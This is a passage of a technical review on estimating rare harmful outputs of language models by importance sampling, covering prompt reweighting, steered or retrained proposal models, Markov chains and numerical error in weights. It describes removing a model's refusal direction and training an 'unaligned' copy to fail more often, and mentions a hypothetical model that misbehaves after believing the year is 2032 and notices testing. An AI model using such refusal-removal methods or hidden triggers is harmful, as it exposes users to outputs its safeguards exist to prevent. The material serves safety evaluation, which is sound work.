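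Wu remarks that the way of estimating Z matters little in practice because most of the error comes from other steps. That probably depends on τ. Suppose the target's logit is normally distributed over random prompts, and the model fails when the logit is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a million prompts. If τ shifts the average logit all the way to this threshold, the model fails on half the samples. But half of the denominator's expected value comes from prompts with a logit at or below the original average, which now turn up only about once in a million samples. A run of 65,536 independent samples would usually contain no such prompts, so its estimate would usually be too high. If τ shifts the average only halfway, the model fails on only 0.9% of samples, but 65,536 independent samples would give a relative error of about 8%.

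An evaluator can also use several values of τ instead of one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples of responses from several biased simulations, using an estimator from molecular physics. The same idea applies to prompts, where weakly biased walks cover the ordinary prompts and strongly biased ones reach the failures.

### An interaction between two tokens

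Wu adds the random walk because token reweighting captures only the average linear effect of each token. A small example shows what reweighting can miss. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and each is independently A with probability 0.001, B with probability 0.001, and otherwise a filler. The target's logit is 14 for AA and BB, −14 for AB and BA, and 0 if either token is a filler. The highest competing logit is always 10, so the model fails only on AA and BB, at a rate of two in a million.

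Putting A in the first position raises the target's logit by 14 if the second token is A and lowers it by 14 if the second token is B. These cases are equally likely, so the average gradient is zero. The same holds for putting B first. Token reweighting therefore stays at the original distribution, apart from small fluctuations between batches. About 88% of runs with 65,536 prompts return an estimate of zero.

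An independent proposal could have worked here. If A and B each had probability one half at both positions, the model would fail on half the draws, all with the same weight. The averaged gradients don't lead to that proposal. But if there were a thousand such tokens instead of two, and the model failed on any matching pair, an independent proposal that covered all the pairs evenly would produce a match only once in a thousand draws.

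With τ = 1, the random walk's long-run distribution gives AA and BB a combined probability of 71%, split evenly. The walk is slow to reach either pair because the gradient is zero when both tokens are fillers. It has to pick up an A or B by chance, which takes about 500 steps, and half the time it drops the token again before completing the pair. Reaching a failure therefore takes about 1,000 steps, and returning to two fillers takes about 2,400. On Wu's schedule, walks that start from fillers would spend about 65% of their recorded steps on failures. With that share, the estimator gives 1.6 in a million, about a fifth below the true rate.

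### Results by method and model size

The table shows the average error of both methods on the one-layer model, measured so that a perfect estimate has zero error. The constant guess is the best single number for all the targets. It stands in for plain sampling, which almost always returns an estimate of zero at these rates.

| Input distribution | Constant guess | Token reweighting | Random walk |
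|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 2.59 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| Capitalized words from code | 2.59 | 1.20 | 2.02 |
| Code ending in a colon | 2.78 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Code starting with "if" | 2.24 | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| Screamed capitals | 2.66 | 1.48 | 2.40 |
| English | 1.91 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 2.61 | 1.64 | 2.15 |
| Word list | 2.55 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| Average | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |

Token reweighting had the lower error on five of the eight distributions, but the random walk did better on larger models. On hexadecimal prompts with a two-layer model, token reweighting had an error of 2.67, hardly better than the constant guess at 2.88, while the walk had an error of 1.50. ARC (the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work) suggests that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to interactions between tokens. This explanation fits the two-token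 example. However, the table shows that which method is better depends heavily on the input distribution as well as on model size.

On average, both methods also outperformed the study's alternatives, which fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits. ARC was more interested in those alternatives, so its preference does not explain the result.

Wu and Hilton computed these errors after fitting a correction curve to each method's output, so the errors do not show how far off a raw estimate is likely to be. They fitted the curve because the methods often returned zero, which would have made the error infinite. Token reweighting returns zero when none of its 65,536 prompts produces the target, and the random walk returns zero when none of its 32 walks is at a failing prompt during a recorded step. Such a zero is less informative than one from plain sampling. If a plain sample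 of 65,536 prompts contains no failures, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 5 in 100,000 on the failure rate. The rule does not apply to samples from a proposal that may have avoided the failures.

### A faster walk, and a larger model

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a later paper cited by Yang and colleagues, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed in this setting. They note that each step of the walk needs a forward and a backward pass on a candidate prompt, even if the candidate is then rejected. Their variant, delayed acceptance, first screens the replacement token with a quick gradient-based test, then runs the full model and the usual acceptance test only on candidates that pass. In the standard form of this technique, the second test corrects for the first, so the long-run distribution stays the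 same.

On the one-layer model, the variant took 16.4% less time than the original walk, with comparable accuracy. It was also faster on the two- and four-layer models. The speedup is modest, and it doesn't help when the walk cannot find the failures. On GPT-2, the estimates from both versions were far from the true values and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with rates near one in a billion and a budget of 65,536 calls, the walk rarely reaches a failing prompt and the effective sample size is tiny.

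Yang and colleagues had similar trouble with the method of Dorman and colleagues, which also explores text through small changes. The method estimated the more frequent events accurately but found no events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small changes, which make it hard to find failures that are isolated from one another.

### When searching for a failing prompt is hopeless

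Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if at least one sampled prompt makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton conclude that the task is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train on them. If nobody can find such an input, the estimate will probably be zero.

A failure can be hard to find even when its probability is easy to estimate. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is quick to compute but practically impossible to invert. Suppose the model fails when the first 30 bits of the hash are zero. Treating the bits as random coin flips gives a failure rate of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. But the hash doesn't show whether one input is closer to failure than another, so a search can only try inputs one by one, and importance sampling has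 no advantage over plain sampling.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a less artificial case, in which a model behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. An evaluator could change the dates in news articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and conclude it is being tested. Neither proposal would help much unless the target's logit rose gradually as the prompts became more convincing.

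A good jailbreak search can still be a poor proposal distribution. The search only has to find one failing prompt, but Hilton points out that a proposal should cover the failures broadly.

### Prompts from a simulated user

A language model acting as a user could write more realistic prompts, and p(x) would still be computable. But both methods would have to change, because token reweighting is defined only for independent tokens, and the walk relies on independence to draw replacements with little computation.

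One way to adapt token reweighting is to add sᵢ(v)/τ to the log-probabilities of the user model at position i and renormalize over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole prompt under the proposal is again a product of known numbers, so the estimate remains unbiased. In real sentences, though, the fifth token may be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in the next, so a fixed bonus for each position would push tokens into places where they don't fit, and the weights would vary more. A bonus that depends on the text so far avoids this, but it makes the proposal close to a second language model.

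The walk takes more computation in real text, because replacing a token changes the probability of everything that follows, rather than a single factor of p(x) as it does with independent tokens. The user model therefore has to score every candidate prompt. Finding the replacements that fit both the earlier and the later text would take one run of the user model per token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 runs per step with GPT-2's vocabulary. The evaluator can instead draw replacements based on the earlier text alone and let the acceptance test account for the later text, but the walk will then reject many of them.

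Changing one token at a time can also trap the walk. To get from "a hotel in Paris, France" to "a hotel in Tokyo, Japan", it has to pass through "Paris, Japan" or "Tokyo, France", which have very low probability under the user model. The program can avoid this by cutting the prompt at a random point and sampling a new ending from the user model. For prompts of fixed length, the user model's probabilities then cancel from the acceptance ratio, leaving only exp((M(x′) − M(x))/τ). But no gradient guides the new ending, so it will often lose whatever had raised the target's logit.

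Both methods also have a problem with realistic failures, because they use the gradient of a single token's logit. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and that the failures of real concern probably involve long responses or actions in the outside world. For these, the evaluator needs another score that rises as a prompt gets closer to failure, because a yes-or-no judgment provides no gradient to follow.

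## Importance sampling over the model's outputs

For a fixed prompt x, importance sampling needs the probability p(y | x) that the model under test assigns to a response y, which can be computed in one pass over the finished response. If the proposal is also a language model, q(y | x) can be computed the same way. Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities because the product of the probabilities can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A response with a log-probability of −310 under the original model and −301 under the proposal has a weight of e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100.

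The remaining difficulty is finding a good proposal distribution. Researchers have tried steering the model, retraining a copy of it, and editing its responses step by step.

### A steered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations while it generates text. They compare the activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove. The steered model then answers requests that the original nearly always refuses. Stronger steering produces harmful responses more often, but they resemble the original model's harmful responses less, so the importance weights vary more.

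Two refinements keep the proposal close to the original model. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits the ratio for each token but not the product over a long response. The second generates only the first t tokens with the steered model and lets the original model finish. Every later token has a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight is a product of t ratios however long the response is. In the earlier 500-token example, switching after 100 tokens reduces the loss of effective sample size from a factor of 148 to a factor of 2.7. However, the original model may go back to refusing after the switch.

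The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together make up a setting, which Angell and colleagues choose by the cross-entropy method. They generate k responses with randomly chosen settings, weight them back to the original model, and give each candidate setting φ the loss

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) f(yᵢ) log q_φ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Only failing responses contribute to the loss, which is low when a setting gives high probability to the failures that the original model would be most likely to produce. For a single prompt, minimizing the expected loss is the same as minimizing D, the divergence that determines the necessary sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result. The program can evaluate a new setting on the stored responses without generating more, but a kind of failure that is missing from those responses can't affect which setting the program chooses.

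For the main test, Angell and colleagues tuned one proposal per model on 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and used it for all 313. They then drew 1,000 weighted responses to each request and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain responses. Most of the estimates agreed closely. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 weighted responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also varied the steering strength, and for all five models the tuned proposal had a lower mean squared error than the alternatives.

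A smaller test estimated how often two models made things up or flattered the user. It used 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an animal that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

### What 10,000 plain responses can confirm

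The reference limits how much this agreement can show, because the smallest positive rate that 10,000 plain responses can give is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference was zero, about 257 of the 313 for Olmo-3-7B. This also distorts the comparison for rare failures. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the reference is zero about 90% of the time. Otherwise the reference is at least ten times too high, so a perfectly accurate weighted estimate would look at least ten times too low.

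Some published estimates are far too low for the reference to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 × 10⁻¹², which a reference of 10,000 plain responses usually can't distinguish from one in a million.

If that estimate came from 1,000 weighted responses, the weights of the failing ones added up to 5 × 10⁻⁹. One more failing response with a weight of 0.001 would have raised the estimate to one in a million, 200,000 times higher. The steered model produced harmful responses that Phi-4 is extremely unlikely to produce, but there may be other harmful responses that Phi-4 is more likely to produce and the steered model rarely does. Importance sampling with too few samples usually underestimates the rate, so the figure is weak evidence that the true rate is near 5 × 10⁻¹².

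### Reasoning and conversations

Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first, but give formulas for other cases. For a reasoning model, the weight must cover both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Nobody can compute the probability of the answer alone, for the same reason as with a test prompt written from a private plan.

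In a conversation, a second model can play the user. It responds to a given conversation the same way whether the original model or the proposal is replying, so its probabilities cancel and the weight includes only the tested model's replies. These formulas keep the estimator unbiased, but the weights can still become very unequal over thousands of tokens. Steering only a short opening limits this problem only if the opening determines whether the model fails. That is plausible for a refusal, but less so for an agent that makes a destructive mistake an hour into a task.

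### Training the proposal

Tuning by cross-entropy requires sampled failures, and at a failure rate of one in a billion the sample may contain none. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to fail more often. The training uses a surrogate, a quantity that can be computed for any response and that rises as the failure becomes more likely. The judge's yes-or-no verdict still defines the failure, so an imperfect surrogate doesn't bias the final estimate as long as the support condition holds.

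In the main tests, a response counts as a "failure" if it contains a particular rare token, which is harmless. The surrogate S is the log-probability that the proposal gives this token, averaged over positions. S is informative even when the token never appears, because the model gives every token some probability at every step.

Training on the surrogate alone would concentrate the proposal on a few easy ways to fail. A penalty R therefore measures how far the proposal has moved from the original:

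R(y) = Σₗ Σᵤ q(u | y₍<ₗ₎) log [ q(u | y₍<ₗ₎) / p(u | y₍<ₗ₎) ]

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the outer sum over positions in the response. The training proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws 128 responses from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the original model.
2. It changes the proposal's parameters slightly to increase the average of S − λR.
3. It computes the effective sample size of the batch and raises λ if the weights are too unequal, or lowers λ if they are more equal than necessary. Once 10% of responses fail, it uses only the weights of the failing ones.
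4. After 300 rounds, it freezes the proposal and draws fresh responses for the estimate.

The penalty is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence because it averages over the proposal's samples instead of the original model's. The estimate's variance depends on the χ² divergence among failures, which is hard to measure because a batch of 128 samples usually misses the failures that contribute most to it. The reverse divergence is easier to measure because it depends mostly on responses that the proposal draws often. When Yang and colleagues tried a penalty based on χ² instead, the failing responses' weights spread over many more orders of magnitude.

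The penalty can't recover a kind of failure that the surrogate doesn't reward, so it is more important for the surrogate to cover all the failures than to exclude everything else. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data. A surrogate that rewards any delete command also rewards harmless attempts made without the permissions. Those attempts waste samples, but the judge scores them zero. A surrogate that rewards only one of several delete commands is worse, because the proposal may almost never produce the others.

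### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using responses of 10 to 50 tokens. The events included single tokens, combinations of three tokens, and text that a simple classifier marks as profane. They aimed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The table gives some results for GPT-2 Small. The first two rows are geometric means over ten events each.

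| Event | Response length | True rate | Plain responses needed | Weighted responses needed | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87.3 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token | 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order | 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
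| Three common tokens in order | 10 | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

For single-token events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the saving was above 800-fold at all three response lengths, even with the accuracy target tightened to a factor of about three. With 128 weighted responses after training, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate for events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

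The time saved depends strongly on how rare failures are, because training takes a fixed amount of time. On GPT-2 Small, training takes as long as generating about 46,000 plain responses. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ responses to meet the factor-of-ten target, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Training therefore saves time only for failure rates below about one in 15,000. For text that the classifier rated as more than 99.9% likely to be profane, 64 weighted responses replaced 34,858 plain ones, but training took more time than this saved.

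Yang and colleagues also found that events were consistently harder when three tokens could appear in any order, and a proposal for these events has to cover all six orders. In another small test, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for events that also allowed or required other words. The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate rewarded.

The main reason for caution about real failures is that nobody has a surrogate for harmful advice or a destructive sequence of tool calls as good as the one in the single-token tests, which is almost the event itself. The results show that training can produce a good proposal when the surrogate guides it toward the event. The single-token tests checked this against precise reference values, which the steering test lacked.

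Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Angell and colleagues, because that method needs examples of the target behavior and observed failures for tuning. They also tested simpler proposals that add a fixed vector to the model's activations or logits. When they searched for these vectors with a version of the cross-entropy method, the proposals were not measurably more efficient than plain sampling on 50-token responses. Gradient training made the same kinds of proposal more efficient, but still less efficient than proposals that change the model's weights.

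### Chains of edited responses

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* doesn't need a second model. It multiplies the probability of each response, p(y | x), by exp(b φ(y)) / Z(b), where φ(y) is the response's score, b is the strength of the bias, and Z(b) is again an unknown constant. Wu and Hilton's random walk tilts the distribution of prompts in the same way. The random walk over responses, a Markov chain, cuts the current response y at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It accepts the new response y′ with probability min(1, exp(b(φ(y′) − φ(y)))).

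An example in the conference slides for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses the prompt "The sky is" and a score for how hard the text is to read. A new ending raises the score from −3.86 to 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next ending would lower the score to 0.91, and the chain accepts it with probability 0.87, which corresponds to a bias of 0.1.

The estimator from molecular physics mentioned earlier, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), pools the samples from several biases as if they all came from one mixture. If a share aₖ of the samples has bias bₖ, each response gets the weight

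w(y) = 1 / Σₖ [ aₖ exp(bₖ φ(y)) / Z(bₖ) ]

The program estimates all the constants Z(bₖ) from the same samples by solving simultaneous equations. The model's probabilities cancel, so the evaluator only needs to be able to generate text from a given beginning. As with the walk over prompts, the estimate is consistent but biased.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They fixed a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest and estimated how often the 100-token continuation would be very hard to read or have a very high or low probability. For each score, they ran chains at ten biases in each direction, with 40,000 steps per chain at each bias. They added 200,000 plain responses, which made up about 3% of the pooled samples. These work like a defensive mixture because they keep every weight below about 35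 if the estimated constants are accurate.

For comparison, they generated 4.2 million responses by plain sampling, using about the same total number of tokens. The chains reached much further into the tails and, according to the slides, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10⁸. However, 4.2 million responses are too few to confirm rates far below one in a million, so the estimates for the far tails have not been independently checked.

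Dorman and colleagues' test of longer chains gives some reason to doubt their estimates. When they doubled the length of the chains, most estimates changed little, but a few in the tails changed by nearly as much as their final value. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. The change was also often about half the width of the confidence interval. They computed the intervals by resampling whole chains, which can't reveal an error that all the chains share.

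Strongly biased chains also tended to get stuck. One produced a story that broke down into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The model gives this unreadable text a fairly high probability, so the search found a real and unexpected flaw. But almost any new ending makes such text more readable, so the chain rejects new endings and keeps returning the same response.

As with prompts, a yes-or-no failure can't serve as the score. Dorman and colleagues propose a graded score instead, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe content. MBAR can still estimate the rate of the yes-or-no failure from the pooled samples.

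Yang and colleagues used this option to test the method on five token events with known rates, with their own surrogate as the score. They allowed it 128,000 responses, which they counted as 1.38 times the computing time of Iterative Unalignment with training. The results explain the cutoff near one in 100,000 mentioned earlier:

| True rate | Estimate from the chains | Estimate from Iterative Unalignment |
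|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the two events that the chains found, the target token was only about two to six times as common as in plain sampling, whereas 17% to 62% of responses from the trained proposals contained the target. The biases were the same for every event, so stronger ones might have reached rarer events, but they might also have made the chains get stuck.

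### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A method published in May 2026 gives up the weights, and unbiasedness with them, in exchange for a cheaper estimate. It needs a less safe variant of the model and blends the logits of the two:

z(α) = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_variant

The blend goes from the variant at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of that rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1.

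The line should be nearly straight in the simple case where one token decides whether the model refuses or complies. Under the softmax, the log odds of complying are the difference between two logits, so they change exactly linearly with α. If the variant complies half the time and the original once in a million, the odds at α are 10^(−6α). At α = 1/3, about 1% of responses comply, so a few hundred responses are enough to measure the rate.

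Even here the extrapolation is slightly off. A line through the exact log-rates from α = 0.05 to α = 0.35 predicts 2.4 failures in a million instead of 1, because the odds and the probability differ when failures are common. Fitting the log-odds would remove the error in this example.

A more serious error arises if the original model has another way to fail that the variant doesn't make more likely. Suppose these failures add 10 in a million to the true rate and stay about that rare along the whole path. They are too rare to show up where the evaluator measures, so the line still predicts 2.4 in a million, while the true rate is now 11 in a million. Drawing more responses at the same values of α doesn't help. Importance sampling can also miss these failures in any one run, but its average over repeated runs is still correct.

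The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts. Among the prompts that got no compliant answer in 100 responses, they tried to predict which would get at least one in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling in that test drew whole responses from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The test also measured only how well each method ranked the prompts, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would have received the same score.

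The extrapolation has an advantage for long tasks because it needs only a count of failures. It has no weights that could become unequal over thousands of tokens, so the evaluator can apply it to a whole conversation. But it seems better suited to deciding which prompts to examine more closely than to supporting a claim about a failure rate.

### From one prompt to many

An estimate for one prompt becomes an estimate of the overall failure rate by averaging. The evaluator draws m prompts from the input distribution, estimates r(x) for each, and reports

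μ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ r̂(xⱼ)

If each r̂ is unbiased for its own prompt, μ̂ is unbiased for μ, provided that estimates of zero stay in the average. For Olmo-3-7B, dropping the requests without an observed failure would make the average more than five times as large as it is over all 313 requests. Replacing zeros with a small positive number, as Angell and colleagues do for their comparison plots, would also bias the average upward.

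With k weighted responses per prompt, the variance is

( Var[r(x)] + E[v(x)] / k ) / m

where v(x) is the variance of a single weighted response to the prompt x. This is the earlier formula for plain sampling with v(x) in place of r(x)(1 − r(x)). A good proposal for responses reduces v(x) but has no effect on Var[r(x)], the variation between prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a 1% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, so the failure rate is one in a million. A sample of 313 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. Even if the evaluator could learn r(x) exactly for every sampled prompt, they would need a million prompts to get a relative error of 10%. With 500 weighted responses to each, that comes to 500 million model calls, five times as many as plain sampling needs.

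The evaluator would do better to draw one weighted response to each of many prompts. If 30% of the proposal's responses to the dangerous prompts are failures, with equal weights, about 3.3 million prompts are enough. That is one-thirtieth of the number needed for plain sampling, but it requires a proposal that works on prompts nobody has examined individually. If one prompt in a million always produces a failure and the rest never do, this method needs as many prompts as plain sampling.

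Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's, and building a model of ordinary users to supply realistic prompts. The combined weight would be the prompt's ratio p(x)/q(x) times the response's ratio p(y | x)/q(y | x). This estimator is unbiased if q can produce every failure that p can, but using it requires computing p(x) and finding a proposal that samples dangerous prompts often enough.

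## Errors in the token probabilities behind the weights

A response's importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small errors in the token probabilities can compound into a large error in the weight. The weight is wrong if the program scores different tokens from the ones the proposal drew, the decoding settings discard some tokens, rounding differs between two computations, or some of the probabilities are unavailable.

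### One text, many token sequences

A vocabulary that contains "password" may also contain "pass" and "word", so a model can write the same text as different token sequences. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) explains that most language models assign probabilities to token sequences, not directly to strings of characters. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells it. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, returns only one of these sequences, called the canonical tokenization.

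The sum is easy to compute if each token is independent of the others, as in the simple model behind *What Language is This?* (2026). But in a language model, each token's probability depends on the exact tokens before it. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the sum is then #P-hard to compute, so an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist. It also estimated the sum by importance sampling over tokenizations and found that the canonical sequence had practically all of the probability in the cases it tested.

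Usually the evaluator doesn't need the sum. If the proposal draws a token sequence and the evaluator scores that same sequence under both models, the weight is exact, even though the judge reads only the text. vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, returns the token IDs with each response, so the evaluator can store them.

Bias arises when the evaluator keeps only the text and tokenizes it again before scoring. Suppose that, when writing a certain failing text, the original model uses the canonical tokens 99% of the time and the proposal uses them 80% of the time. The numerator of the weight then includes 99% of the text's probability under the original model, but the denominator includes only 80% of its probability under the proposal, so the text's average contribution to the estimate is about 24% too high. The contribution would be too low if the proposal used the canonical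 tokens more often than the original model. Steering or retraining might well make unusual tokenizations more common, so results for ordinary models may not hold for a proposal. The evaluator can detect the problem by comparing the new token sequence with the one the proposal drew.

If the two models have different tokenizers, the evaluator has to retokenize each draw with the original model's tokenizer. A safe approach is to give a weight of zero to every draw that isn't canonical under the proposal's own tokenizer. For the rest, the weight is the canonical sequence's probability under the original model divided by the drawn sequence's probability under the proposal. The expected estimate is then the rate of failures that the original model writes canonically, which is never above the true rate and probably close to it.

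### Decoding settings that discard tokens

Many deployed models never draw the least likely tokens. Top-k decoding keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p decoding keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes a rule that drops every token below a fixed probability. Lists of banned tokens and grammar constraints also exclude tokens, because the engine sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, as *FlashSampling* (2026) notes. In each case the engine rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

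A truncated proposal can break the support condition, which makes the estimate too low on average. It can also make the estimate too high if the engine reports probabilities from before the truncation. Let m be the share of probability that survives the truncation at a given step. The proposal draws a surviving token with its reported probability divided by m, so using the reported probability makes the denominator of the weight too small. If m averages 0.99, the weight of a 500-token response is about 150 times too large.

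This mistake is easy to make because, according to a forum reply, *How to get probs directly*, version 1 of vLLM computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before it applies the temperature, top-k or top-p. An evaluator who can get the probabilities from both before and after these steps can compare them. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's full probability divided by its top-k probability equals the share of probability that the top-k cut keeps, so the ratio can't exceed one.

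The numerator can also be computed for the wrong model. Suppose the deployed model uses top-p decoding but the evaluator computes p(y | x) without it. The estimate then includes failures that contain a discarded token, even though the deployed model can never produce them. It also gives too little weight to failures made only of surviving tokens, because truncation makes them more likely. If m, the total probability of the surviving tokens at each step, averages 0.97, a 100-token failure of this kind is about 21 times as likely in deployment as the evaluator calculates. The overall estimate can be too high or too low.

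*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured one small reasoning model's accuracy at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, but compared the probabilities from two engines at temperature 1 without top-p. An evaluator who wants the failure rate in deployment has to apply the deployed settings, including any top-p cutoff, to the original model's logits at every step. A response that contains a token those settings discard then gets a weight of zero, and the proposal only has to cover the responses that the deployed model can produce.

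### Rounding, batches and engines

Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. That order can change with the hardware, the software and the batch (the set of prompts that the engine processes together). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab considers the batch a primary reason identical requests to a commercial model return different answers.

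In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test question 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, while about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved in absolute terms, though the logits varied by about the same amount at every probability. Small absolute changes can still matter for rare failures, because a weight's accuracy depends on the relative errors in the probabilities. Raising a rare token's logit by 0.02 raises its probability by about 2%, whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

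In those tests, larger batches caused more variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found less variation with larger batches, and signs that using more processors increases variation. The evaluator therefore has to measure the errors on the system that will produce the weights.

The errors can be larger if one engine draws the responses and another scores them. Developers often work this way in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded responses, and they have measured the mismatch with identical model parameters:

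- Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a difference in log-probability below 0.001 per token when the sampling engine used the common 16-bit format BF16. With an 8-bit format the difference was about 0.02 per token, and it reached 8.9 over long responses, a factor of about 7,000.
- In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference was small, but for a few extreme tokens it was near 1.0, a factor of 2.7.
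- Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found much larger extremes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks a token passes through.

Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew with response length. It was about 24 times smaller with FP16, another 16-bit format, which stores numbers more precisely than BF16 but covers a narrower range.

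The effect on a weight depends on whether the errors are random or steady. Suppose the errors in the token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Over 1,000 tokens, the variances add up to 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4. The exponential of a normal variable with mean zero and variance 0.4 has a mean of e^0.2, so the average weight is about 22% too high. A steady error of 0.005 per token over the same 1,000 tokens adds up to 5 and multiplies the weight by e⁵, about 150.

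| Error in each token's log-ratio | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 0.02 | 2% too high | 22% too high | 2.7 times too high |
| Steady, 0.001 | 11% too high | 2.7 times too high | 150 times too high |
| Steady, 0.005 | 1.6 times too high | 150 times too high | 70 billion times too high |

Independent errors with a mean of zero always push the average weight up, because the exponential function magnifies positive errors more than negative ones. Steady errors make the weights too large if they are positive and too small by the same factors if they are negative. To tell the two kinds apart, the evaluator can score the same responses in both engines and plot the difference in log-probability against length. The difference grows in proportion to length if the errors are steady, but only with the square root of length if they are independent.

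The evaluator can avoid bias from a mismatch in the proposal by dividing by the probability that the sampling engine used for each draw. The estimate is then unbiased for the original model as the scoring engine computes it, though the mismatch still adds variance. Users may get a slightly different model, because deployment normally uses the faster sampling engine. The evaluator can instead score both models in the same engine, so that errors common to both cancel in the ratio. This may give steadier weights, but any error that affects only one model still biases the estimate.

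Developers often limit the effect of these errors in training by capping large ratios, for example at 2. Capping correct weights would make a failure-rate estimate too low on average. A better remedy is an engine that rounds identically in sampling and scoring. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* presents one such engine, VeXact, which keeps the order of operations the same regardless of batch size but is slower as a result.

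### Probabilities that the interface withholds

Importance sampling requires the original model's probability for text that another model wrote, but a commercial service may report log-probabilities only for its own responses, or none at all. Angell and colleagues needed the model's parameters for steering, but they suggest that future methods could work with an interface that accepts the beginning of a response and returns the logits that follow.

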